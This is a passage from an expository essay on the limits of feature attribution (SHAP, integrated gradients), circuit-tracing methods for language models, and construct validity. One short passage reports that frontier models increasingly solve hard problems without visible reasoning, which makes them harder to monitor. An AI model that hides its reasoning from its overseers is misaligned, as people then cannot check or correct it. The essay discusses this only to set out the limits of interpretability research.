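A program called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. The overview *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) compares its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The overview describes this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the decision trees. The two kinds of score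 often rank features differently, but the comparison can't show which ranking is better unless relevance is the right standard.

The overview defines scores as "misleading" when they conflict with relevance, but using relevance as the standard is a choice. A feature can count as relevant whether it changes the output for one input in a million or for half of them, so someone else might prefer a standard that accounts for how often a feature matters.

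Whether a feature is relevant also depends on how large a change in output counts. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* allows differences of up to 0.5 in the tree. If $x_2$ is fixed at 1, the output can only be 1 or 1.5. These differ by no more than 0.5, so fixing $x_2$ is enough to guarantee the output, which makes $x_2$ relevant, contrary to the paper's own analysis. The 2026 overview requires the output to stay exactly the same, which makes $x_2$ irrelevant.

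This objection weakens the general claim that SHAP scores are wrong, but it doesn't undermine the example. We can see from the table that $x_2$ makes no difference while $x_1$ is 1, without any definition of relevance. Saying that the scores explain the gap between the output and the average doesn't help either. Knowing $x_1$ alone raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, which closes the gap, yet $x_2$ gets all the credit. The non-zero score does correctly indicate that the model uses $x_2$ for some inputs.

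### How much the worst case matters

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, and a defender of attribution might say that nobody deploys that model. They anticipate this with a result about averages. Take the models $ax^2 - x$ at the input $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let the baseline inputs average zero and their squares average some $m$ between 1/2 and 1. (The printed statement leaves out the condition that the inputs average zero, but the proof needs it.)

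The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 1/2. The score is $a(1 - m) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above $1/(1-m)$, which is greater than 2. When $a$ is between 1/2 and 2, the slope is positive and the score is negative, and this happens about 29% of the time. So a user who infers the sign of the slope from the sign of the score can often be wrong even for simple curves, although this is one family of models with a baseline chosen to make the point.

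What a user can infer from a score depends on what they already know about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on a sample of other inputs without changing that average or those outputs. The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, and for any finite number of explained inputs.

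They find the same pattern for gradients, which are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change.

A limit of this kind would also let a user infer the effect of a small raise from the income score. Suppose we know that the slope changes by at most 0.0004 for each extra thousand of income. The average slope between 20 and 50 is 0.2/30, or about 0.0067, and the slope at 50 can differ from that average by at most 0.0004 × 15 = 0.006. The slope at 50 is therefore positive, so a small enough raise must help. But the user cannot get this limit from the score itself. Limiting only the size of the slope, and not how fast it changes, would not be enough, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with that limit.

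The scores are "uninformative" in the strict sense that they rule out nothing with certainty. Someone with good reason to think most trained models are fairly smooth could still learn something from them. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work.

Scores for many inputs can also support a firm conclusion, but averaging them over the data can mislead. Scientists often discard a feature if its average absolute SHAP score over their data is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model on ring-shaped data in which one feature scores exactly zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on it. SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, which creates inputs off the ring, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's effect in the score.

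They then prove that if the feature scores zero at every combination of values that such mixing can produce, the output does not depend on it and the scientist can safely discard it. They also prove a version for small average scores. The only extra step in the remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. Here a score supports the inference people want to draw from it, but the support comes from a new theorem about that inference, not from the uniqueness of the Shapley value.

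### Questions the scores were not meant to answer

Defenders can also reply that attribution scores divide the gap between an output and a baseline output, and that nobody claimed they would predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree, since they blame the failure on a mismatch between completeness and the questions people ask. If so, the methods have no mathematical fault, but users need other methods for recourse and for finding spurious features, two common reasons for calculating the scores.

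The score also doesn't help much in predicting the effect of changing a feature to its baseline value. In the income example, it correctly gives the effect of replacing 50 with 20. But when features interact, the score can differ from this effect, even though the effect seems to be what the score is defined to measure. Replacing the smoke sensor's "active" with "inactive" lowers the AND alarm's output by 1 and leaves the OR alarm's output unchanged, and the sensor's score matches neither result.

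Despite their results, Günther and colleagues think the scores can still be a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. An engineer who sees a high score on a watermark can erase the watermark and run the model again. A patient or loan applicant who receives only the scores usually can't check them this way.

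## From input scores to the computation inside the network

An engineer who erases a watermark and runs the model again learns more about how the output depends on the input. A claim about the model's reasoning also concerns the steps between input and output. Implementation invariance, one of the five axioms, is an obstacle for such claims because a method that satisfies it can't distinguish between two networks with the same input-output function.

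### Two ways to find a maximum

Network A computes $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. It starts from the first number and adds any amount by which the second exceeds it. Network B computes $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which starts from the second number instead. Each network has one hidden unit, the ReLU, and both return the larger of the two numbers for every input.

On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ everywhere after the baseline, so the output rises at slope 1 with $x_1$ and doesn't respond to $x_2$. Integrated gradients therefore gives (3, 0) for both networks. The Shapley value gives (2.5, 0.5) for both. But at this input the hidden unit is 0 in network A and 2 in network B. Setting it to 0 leaves A's output at 3 and lowers B's output to 1.

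In network B, $x_1$ affects the output only through the hidden unit. Along the line, the second number adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 1 through the hidden unit, and its integrated gradients score is the sum of these effects, 0. Neither effect occurs in network A.

The same argument applies to any such pair. Let $\phi(N, x, x')$ be the scores for network $N$, and suppose that $N$ and $M$ compute the same function but only $N$ has some internal property.

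1. By implementation invariance, $\phi(N, x, x') = \phi(M, x, x')$ for every input $x$ and every baseline $x'$.
2. Any test for the property that uses only the scores therefore gives a positive result for both networks with the same probability $h$.
3. The test is right about $N$ with probability $h$ and right about $M$ with probability $1 - h$. These add up to 1, which is no better than guessing.

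This is the same bound as in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but in their setting users could get around it by running the model on altered inputs. That doesn't help here, because the two networks give the same output for every input. Calculating scores for more inputs or baselines doesn't help either.

In two exceptional cases, the scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. First, some Shapley methods remove a word by masking it from the network's attention, which interferes with the network's internals. Second, at the input (3, 3), the straight line runs along the kink of the maximum function, where integrated gradients is undefined. Common software assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at the kink and would return (3, 0) for network A and (0, 3) for network B. These scores differ only because of that programming convention.

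The scores still put some limits on the computation. The Shapley score of 0.5 for $x_2$ shows that the output depends on $x_2$. Any network that computes this function must therefore carry information about $x_2$ from input to output, but the scores don't show how.

### Scores for written reasoning

The same limit applies when researchers score the reasoning that a language model writes out. Du and colleagues scored each step by letting a model continue from it many times. Those continuations depend only on the model's next-word probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities would get the same scores even if they calculated those probabilities differently.

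A step may also score zero because it restates something the network had already computed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When a model does that, there are no written steps to score.

### Scoring internal components

The obvious response is to score the network's parts as well as its inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues note that one could widen the definition of an attribution method to include the model's implementation, though their own theorems cover only the function the model computes.

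Two of the inventors of integrated gradients had already extended it to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the *conductance* of a hidden unit $y$ as the part of the integrated gradients scores that passes through it:

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Both slopes are measured along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In network A, the hidden unit stays at 0 along this line, so its conductance is 0. In network B, the unit's value rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$, so its conductance is 3 − 1 = 2. In both networks, conductance for this input matches the effect of removing the unit.

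Several of the axioms carry over to conductance. The conductances in any one layer add up to the output minus the baseline output, if we count connections that bypass the layer. In network B, the hidden unit's 2 and the direct connection's 1 add up to 3. A unit scores zero if changing the unit never affects the output, or if changing the inputs never affects the unit. Conductance also satisfies a form of linearity. However, Dhamdhere and colleagues say they have no proof that conductance is the only method of its kind. They argue that it is a natural use of the chain rule and support it with experiments.

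Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance by removing filters, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern across an image, from an image classifier with 5,484 of them. When they removed the filters with the highest conductance, the classification changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters ranked highest by a rival method changed the classification for only five images. Across filters, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the classifier's score when a single filter was removed. A simpler measure, the filter's activation multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that activation, had a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope.

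Implementation invariance no longer holds for the network as a whole, but it still holds for the parts between the chosen units. Conductance depends only on the function from the inputs to a layer and the function from that layer to the output, so two networks that share both functions get the same conductances, even if they compute the first function by different steps. Choosing units closer together leaves fewer of these differences undetected.

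We also have to choose which units to score. If we replace B's hidden unit with two copies that each have half the weight, the network behaves as before, but each copy gets a conductance of 1. This choice is harder in language models, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually call these units features, but we will call them learned units to distinguish them from input features.

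In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether learned units are necessary. They tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where it has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, such as "is" and "are". They scored the model's components and kept the highest-scoring ones as a *circuit*, a part of the network that is supposed to produce the behaviour. Then they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over the data. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of learned units.

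For some of these tests they used a version of integrated gradients that moves one component $v$ at a time from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the actual one, while the rest of the network runs on the actual sentence. Adding up the slope of the output over that range gives

$$\text{score}(v) = m\bigl(v(x)\bigr) - m\bigl(v(x')\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb. Calculated exactly, this is the effect of changing a single component. It is a kind of deletion score, and like the spam filter's deletion scores it need not add up to the total. It shares its name with the method in the uniqueness theorems, but they don't apply to it.

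Arora and colleagues found better circuits with RelP than with integrated gradients in almost all of their comparisons. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear ones that agree with them on the given input. It also uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sundararajan and colleagues criticised in 2017 for violating implementation invariance. That criticism matters little when the aim is to find which components a particular network uses. Part of RelP's advantage may come from numerical error in integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues approximated with ten steps.

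### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, introduced a method that scores the connections between components as well as the components themselves. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from a prompt to the model's next word. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used these graphs.

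Language models usually alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each word. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a substitute that imitates the MLPs using millions of learned units, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
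2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. This gives a *replacement model*.
3. For one prompt, add error terms that make up for every difference between the transcoder's output and the original. Also hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they had in the original model.
4. Draw an arrow from each active unit to the later units it affects, with a weight equal to the unit's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
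5. Remove the units and arrows with little influence on the output.

Before the last step, the weights of the arrows into a unit add up to its total input, so a form of completeness holds at every unit. Step 3 also makes the direct effects between units linear. For linear functions, the Shapley value, integrated gradients and deletion all give the same scores, as we saw for additive models, so we don't need a uniqueness theorem to choose the weights. The important choices come earlier, in building the replacement model.

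The adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the match is exact because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts from this test if the original was wrong or very confident on them. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a smaller model on the paper's own prompts, and concludes from this that a poor replacement is not why it didn't find a certain kind of circuit.

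Matching outputs don't establish that two networks compute them by the same steps. Judged by outputs alone, network A would be a perfect substitute for network B, but using A to explain B would still give the wrong account of the hidden unit. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes the same point with sorting algorithms, which can put a list in order by very different procedures. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the graph is first an explanation of the substitute. Whether it also explains the original depends on how faithful the substitute is.

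Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how a graph might misdescribe the model it is meant to explain. When a model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", a transcoder trained layer by layer showed a chain of seven units for Copenhagen, each activating the next. Copenhagen and Denmark units also reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen units into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid that interaction. If the original model works like the longer chain, the simpler graph is wrong about how it works.

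Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out how the model chose where to attend. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose (B) because it had internally marked (B) as correct, but not how it determined that (B) was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

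Error terms can also hide most of the computation, since the graph shows what they affect but not where they come from. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. The best transcoder tested in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged 0.617 over 100 prompts, so more than a third of the influence still came from error terms. That transcoder's "completeness score" of 0.902 is a more lenient measure of the same thing and is unrelated to the completeness axiom. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) is suitably cautious in saying that the graphs "(partially)" show the model's steps.

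A graph also depends on its units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that a small set of ordinary neurons, corrected by a trained linear map, reproduced a model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLPs' internal output less well. The paper concludes that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

### What interventions add

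An *intervention* changes something inside the original network and records the effect. It can therefore detect differences that no input score can. For example, setting the hidden unit to 0 distinguishes network A from network B.

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses. To test them, they turned off individual units and compared the effect on later units with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs often identify real effects. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, especially in size, so short chains of influence have better support than long ones.

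Intervening on a hidden unit also requires a replacement value, which raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for the input. Suppose the hidden unit averages 1 over the data in both networks. Replacing its value with this average at the input (3, 1) raises A's output from 3 to 4 and lowers B's from 3 to 2. The unit in network A now appears to matter, although it was inactive and setting it to 0 had no effect. Zero is not necessarily a better replacement, because in a larger network it may produce a combination of activities that never occurs in normal use.

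Another difficulty is that a backup pathway can hide what a signal contributes. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be signals from two earlier parts of a larger network, both with the value 3, and let network A combine them. The output is $3 + \text{ReLU}(3 - 3) = 3$, so the first signal supplies all of it directly and the hidden unit is inactive. If we set the first signal to 0, the hidden unit rises to 3 and the output stays the same. An analyst who made only this change might conclude that the first signal contributed nothing. If we instead cut only the first signal's direct connection to the output, while the hidden unit still receives the original signal, the output falls to 0.

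The first intervention shows that the network can do without the signal, and the second shows that the signal's direct route supplied the output in the normal run. Averaging doesn't resolve this difference. With a baseline of 0, both signals get a Shapley value of 1.5, although only the first signal was supplying the output. In real networks nobody knows all the backups in advance, so researchers may have to remove components in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional component.

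Backups can also make a component seem more important than it is. In activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run of a network into another. A large effect may come from a dormant pathway that the patch has activated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call the assumption that this doesn't happen *pathway exclusivity*. They cite work by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a network's activity along what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and got the expected behaviour. A change along a perpendicular direction produced the same behaviour, so the effect did not show that the network normally used the first direction.

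Inactive units can matter too. Ameisen and colleagues found units in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote saying it can't answer. Other units suppress these when the question is about something familiar. To explain a made-up answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" units were inactive, but the graphs show only active units unless researchers add inactive ones by hand.

### How many mechanisms fit one network

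Several explanations may still fit a network even after unlimited interventions. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the available observations fit only one value of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable by the standards researchers already use. It studies networks small enough to search exhaustively.

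Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in the two ways that researchers usually do:

- *Start with the circuit.* They tested every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.
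- *Start with the algorithm.* They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that corresponded to the intermediate steps. A correspondence counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as the matching change in the network. They found 159 perfect correspondences, including some for each algorithm.

They then trained many networks of different sizes on simple logic functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithmic correspondence. Training a network on more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations but didn't bring it down to one.

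The circuit counts are high partly because circuits didn't have to be as small as possible, so adding a harmless connection to one produced another to count. Méloux and colleagues reply that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single out one explanation either, and that one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. The second approach is harder to dismiss because it requires the network to respond correctly to interventions.

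It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. They found 3,209 circuits in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could search only the last few layers, which have just three neurons each. They acknowledge that the problem might disappear in language models, but want anyone who thinks so to explain why.

Nobody disputes what these small networks do at the level of weights and sums. The conflict is between higher-level descriptions, such as "it computes OR, then AND", and "reasoning" normally refers to something at that level. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we need a unique description at all. They recall that when Makelov and colleagues warned about dormant pathways, defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction and control, but it doesn't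 support a claim that the network reasons in one of these ways rather than another.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Two papers from 2026 propose that researchers state their claims more precisely. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

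| Question | Example | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in a layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off from this layer | The layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change refusal? | The change works under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
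| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this case | The same holds for other prompts |

Evidence for one row doesn't establish a claim in the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often collect evidence of the first two kinds and then describe it as if it were the third. For example, when removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour on the tested prompts, researchers may call that circuit the key cause of the behaviour, although other circuits could have had the same effect.

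They also consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for networks, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. But counterfactual claims about concepts are still hard to verify. To find out what the model would have done if it had "judged the request harmful", researchers first need to know which activity corresponds to that judgement.

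On this ladder, Shapley scores with a fixed baseline summarize interventions on the inputs. They can support claims about the effects of inputs, subject to the problems in the previous section, but they provide no evidence about the effects of components.

Lin and Liu want papers about the internals of networks to list the assumptions needed to infer causes from their data, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They borrow this proposal from economics, where researchers who make causal claims usually state such assumptions. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." For example, a large effect from removing a component shows that the intervention worked but doesn't rule out a parallel pathway.

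To show that the problem is common, they audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five relied on a measure such as the effect of an intervention without separating it from the assumptions behind the causal claim, and three more did so in part. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. None had such a section, and 19 to 26 relied on such a measure, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

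The second audit is weak evidence. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they had little chance of finding a section in the main text. They also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say their counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, since the example of the two signals shows how an intervention can mislead someone who overlooks a backup.

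In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud goes further and requires researchers to state their predictions and choose a test before generating the networks they will try it on. In a study of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds set beforehand. A surviving hypothesis was tested on 300 new networks, an unusually large number of tests for attribution research, and 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct.

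### Axioms that a network can fail

Axioms can also be part of such a test. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for explanations of a particular network. An explanation is a readable program with the same number of steps as the network. The analyst must also supply a way to translate the network's activity into the program's symbols, and a way to translate the symbols back. The program then has to satisfy four conditions:

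- *Prefix equivalence*: when both run from the start, the program and the network reach matching states after every step.
- *Component equivalence*: each step of the program matches the network's step when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- *Prefix replaceability*: using the program for the first few steps of the network doesn't change the final output.
- *Component replaceability*: using the program for any single step doesn't change the final output.

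Each condition may fail on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, which the analyst estimates from test data. The conditions on whole sequences are needed because small errors in single steps can accumulate.

A program can fail these axioms for the network it is supposed to explain, much as rods could fail the conditions for measuring length. The axioms don't guarantee uniqueness, so two different programs may both satisfy them for the same network.

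Palumbo and colleagues tested the idea on a small network, similar to a language model, that they had trained to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula like "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or not $c$)", but with ten brackets and up to five variables. The network must determine whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true, and it was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first half reads the brackets and its second half tests different choices of true and false, using 34 neurons that each respond to certain choices.

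For the first half of the network, the program's states matched the network's on every test formula, if we ignore the order of the two items in a bracket. Replacing that half with the program changed the final answer in about 4% of cases.

They compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one lists the choices that activate each neuron, and the other uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that suppress it. The simpler description got the neurons' combined state wrong for about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. But when each description replaced the network's own steps, the simpler one changed the final answer in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. Anyone who compared only final answers would therefore have preferred the description that predicted the neurons less accurately.

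Palumbo and colleagues also checked a well-known explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The explanation says that the network represents the numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometric identities. It passed with no errors on the test data when two internal states counted as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When states had to agree after rounding to one decimal place, the middle step failed on every input. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the first definition of equality makes the test of the network's internal steps less strict, because it ignores internal differences that have no later effect.

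## Construct validity and what "importance" or "reasoning" would have to mean

Palumbo and colleagues tested explanations written out as programs, so they could compare each step with the network's own. Most claims people base on attribution scores are much less precise. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant's postcode gets the largest Shapley score of any entry on the form. An analyst concludes that the model relied on the postcode. The score has an exact formula, but the formula doesn't define what must be true of the network for "relied on" to apply.

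Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

### Three accounts of construct validity

An employer can check a typing test against how well new staff later type, but psychologists have no such standard for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed defining a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connects constructs to one another and to things people can observe.

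In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is then the better interpretation, provided that the theory of anxiety can explain this pattern. For the bank's model, the analyst would need a theory of what else happens when a model relies on an entry, and would check whether it happens when the score is high.

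Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, applies the idea of validity to interpretations and uses of a score. A researcher writes out the inferences that lead from the score to a conclusion. Kane then judges the interpretation by whether the argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. The bank's argument might run as follows:

1. *Scoring*: the Shapley formula is a suitable rule, and the program has applied it correctly.
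2. *Generalization*: another sample of baseline applicants would give a similar score.
3. *Extrapolation*: a high score means that the model relied on the postcode.
4. *Decision*: the bank should therefore remove postcodes from the model.

The uniqueness theorem can support the choice of formula in step (1) for someone who already accepts the axioms, but it is irrelevant to the other steps.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, illustrates why correlation isn't enough. The loudness of thunder probably correlates perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, but someone who measures the thunder isn't measuring the light.

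The causal account needs care here because a program computes an attribution score from the model, so the score varies with the model whether or not it measures reliance. Training the model to rely more on postcodes would almost certainly change the sum of its weights too, but that sum isn't a measure of reliance. Borsboom describes a valid test as a gateway that lets through the effect of the intended attribute and blocks many others. The analyst therefore needs to show that the score responds to changes in reliance and stays much the same when only other things change. We have already seen attribution scores fail both requirements. Two networks that find a maximum by different steps get the same scores, and a new baseline can change a score while the model stays the same.

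If "reliance" means the Shapley share, the exact score *is* the attribute and cannot be an effect of it. Borsboom calls numbers like this indexes. An example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from salary, education and neighbourhood. On this view, they construct it instead of measuring it, and their choice of variables rests on convention and usefulness.

### Reasoning as a construct

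Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares how these accounts apply to benchmarks, the sets of tasks used to test language models. Researchers often treat a high benchmark score as evidence that a model can reason. On the causal account, they would have to show that reasoning exists as an attribute of the model. Freiesleben thinks that claim is hard to defend, since interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or recalling facts about a place. Kane's account does not require the claim, but it gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is.

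Freiesleben therefore prefers a nomological network, and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning covers narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and correlates with other broad abilities, such as working memory. A language model that scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory would not fit the theory. Researchers would then have to decide whether to change the benchmarks or the theory, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

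Borsboom objects that psychologists' networks are too vague to pick out one attribute. For example, many attributes besides intelligence would correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour. Freiesleben replies that this is a weakness of sparse networks, and that researchers can easily run many more tests on one language model than on one person.

This is a good reply for reasoning as a capability, but not for reasoning as the computation that leads from input to output, because two models that give the same answers by different steps would get the same score on every benchmark. A network for that construct needs laws about what happens inside the model. Freiesleben's objection to the causal account is weaker for the postcode claim than for reasoning in general, because a route from one entry on a form to the output is about as narrow as the mechanisms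 researchers have already found.

### What the claim about the postcode predicts

The table lists some predictions that a theory of reliance might make, and what the Shapley axioms and implementation invariance contribute to each.

| Where | Prediction | Contribution of the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Changing only the postcode on this form changes the output | None, because the score averages this comparison with many others |
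| Inside the network | Copying in the internal signal for a different postcode changes the output in the same way | None, because the score is the same whichever internal route the network uses |
| Other models | A model trained without postcodes gives the postcode a score of zero | Dummy guarantees this, if the value function fills in absent entries independently |
| Other models | Averaging this model's output with that of a model that ignores postcodes halves the score | Linearity guarantees this |
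| Other models | Models trained on data where postcodes predict defaults better give them larger scores | None |

The two guaranteed results don't depend on uniqueness, since the Banzhaf value and deletion scores also satisfy dummy and linearity. These two methods can fail completeness, but the claim about the postcode does not concern the sum of the scores.

A guaranteed result can't support the claim either, because it would occur even if the claim were false. If a psychologist scores a questionnaire by adding the scores of its two halves, the total will equal the sum of those scores whether or not the questionnaire measures anxiety. The first, second and last predictions could be false, so they can provide evidence.

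Even these predictions depend on people agreeing about what reliance is. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either a low income or a postcode on a certain list, and this applicant has both. Changing the postcode alone wouldn't change the refusal. A regulator who takes "relied on" to mean that the outcome would otherwise have been different will say that the model didn't rely on the postcode. An auditor who takes it to mean that the postcode helped to trigger the refusal may say that it did. The postcode's Shapley score is 1/2, which doesn't determine which of them is right.

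Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar disagreement about aggressiveness. One psychologist uses the word for overt assault, and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless users accept substantially the same network. This problem is worse for "importance." A feature may be important because a model would predict badly without it, because changing it would alter one decision, or because it accounts for part of the gap between an output and a baseline. These meanings lead to different predictions, so an analyst has to choose one before collecting evidence.

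### Whether axioms count as evidence

Axioms might count as evidence about a score's content. According to Cronbach and Meehl, researchers can ordinarily establish content validity by deduction, defining a universe of tasks and showing that the test samples it systematically. A spelling test, for example, might sample the words on a school's list. This works only if the test's user accepts that universe as defining what the test should measure.

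The Shapley value has a universe of this kind. If the form has 20 entries, the score for the postcode is a weighted average over all 524,288 subsets of the other 19. The applicant may care only about the comparison that keeps those 19 entries as they are, which gets 5% of the weight. The other 95% goes to comparisons that also replace other entries with baseline values. The axioms are therefore evidence about content only for someone who wants this weighted average.

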